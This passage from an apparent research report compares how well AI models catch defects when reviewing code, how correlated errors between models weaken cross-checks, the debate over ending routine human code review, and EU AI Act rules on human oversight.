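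Another approach is to count how often developers act on an AI reviewer's comments. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 16 tools and more than 22,000 comments. Results varied widely between tools, and developers were more likely to change their code after short comments that included a code snippet. However, a developer may act on a comment that is wrong, and this method misses defects the tool never mentioned.

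Tests with known defects can help show when output can be accepted without a human check. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had AI reviewers examine 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a defect that developers later fixed. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used short AI-written programs that passed the tests shown to the AI but failed hidden ones. Shen and colleagues used 90 AI-written fixes to Django, a widely used web framework, all of which had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests.

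| Test | AI reviewer | Defects caught | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Best systems, using GPT-5.2 or GPT-5-mini | 33% | Not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | 8% | Not measured |
| Dong | GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30% | 16% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 33% | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 53% | 6% |
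| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 49% | 11% |

Even the best of these let through almost half of the defects. Opus at medium effort cost about 9.5 cents per review and Haiku at high effort less than one cent, so the reviews may still be good value despite the low catch rate. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, as in Shen and colleagues' source data, review by Opus at medium effort raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

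The tests may understate what AI reviewers can do. Shen and colleagues and Dong both chose defects that had already survived some testing. What counts as a defect is also debatable. For 32 of Shen and colleagues' 55 wrong patches, an AI model judged that the original bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. Two AI raters reached a similar verdict on 44 of the 57 defects that none of Dong's first three groups of AI reviewers had flagged.

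An AI code reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most defects. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it caught only 8% of the known defects. A team that judged the tool by its comments alone would overrate it.

### Whether an AI reviewer misses the same errors as the author

If two AI reviewers each miss half of all defects and their misses are independent, a quarter of the defects get past both. If they miss the same defects, half get past both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that a panel of ten AI judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*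 (2026) points out that agreement between two models cannot alone show whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that broke specialist rules and asked four AI models to review the code. One bug violated the medical coding rule that the code for an injury's external cause cannot be the main diagnosis, and all four models missed it in all five attempts. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared the swapped values correct every time, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time.

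Automatic tests based on the written rules caught every bug, but they targeted bugs whose location was already known. A real team could write such a test only if somebody knew the rule and thought to include it.

Having a different model review the output helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in documents and code written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

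A checker can also seem more independent because it is stricter. Dong found that the model that wrote a piece of scientific code caught 46.9 percentage points fewer of its defects than a model from another company did. It also flagged less of the correct code (18% compared with 36% in one version of the test), so part of the gap may be because the other company's model flags more code overall.

An independent reviewer can make work worse by rewriting it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and revise solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code.

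| Writer | No review | Revised by Claude | Revised by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's solutions, but the pair cost 44 cents per problem and did slightly worse than Claude alone, which cost 23 cents. As in Lijo's comparison, having the stronger model write the solution was cheaper than having it review another model's work.

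### The argument over ending routine review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring human approval for most changes. People tend to approve AI-written code because it looks right and the tests pass. In Monperrus's view, this approval gives only the appearance of assurance, while the queue of changes awaiting review grows as AI writes code faster. AI agents would review routine changes instead. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

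Monperrus relies partly on how well agents fix bugs, but fixing bugs is a different skill from noticing them. The catch rates above suggest that AI reviewers still miss many defects. However, none of those tests had people review the same code, and Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which human reviewers seldom found deep defects. An AI that catches half of the defects would be much better than a one-minute check that finds 18%, but much worse than a ten-minute check that finds 86%. Monperrus also suggests requiring several AI reviewers to approve a change, but this would help less than it seems if they tend to make the same mistakes.

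In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) defends human review mainly for its other benefits. Reviewers learn how the code works, come to feel responsible for it, and teach junior colleagues how experienced developers think. Developers in Houck's earlier research wanted AI to flag risky changes but did not want it to merge code or take final accountability. Houck also notes that Meta's RADAR team thinks knowledge sharing could suffer as automation expands.

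Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, agrees that these benefits matter but thinks review is a bad way to get them because it comes after the important decisions. Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, would have people design together, program in pairs, and review code only in exceptional cases, such as when a change crosses a security boundary or the team lacks confidence in it.

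Houck and Laycock would both direct human attention to the changes that need it most, but they differ over what happens to the rest. Laycock's proposal works only if teams spend time designing and programming together. Skipping a ten-minute review for each of 1,000 changes frees about 167 hours, but if a manager counts all of them as savings, the team will lose the knowledge it shared through reviews. Responsibility is easier to preserve, because a team can name an owner for every change without asking that person to read every line.

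Outside software, Alex Moehring made a similar case in Wharton's discussion of human-AI teams, suggesting that automating the decisions where the AI is confident and giving people the harder ones may work better than keeping a person nominally involved in every decision. That depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which it was not when Ahuja's models summarised company filings.

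### What European law asks of human oversight

Firms cannot always decide on cost alone whether to check output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must be designed to allow human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that requirement.

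These requirements mostly concern what people must be able to do, not how many outputs they must check. That seems to leave room for sampling or risk-based review, as long as they can still recognise a failure and step in. Having a person in place is not enough. One specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

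According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the duties do not begin until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.
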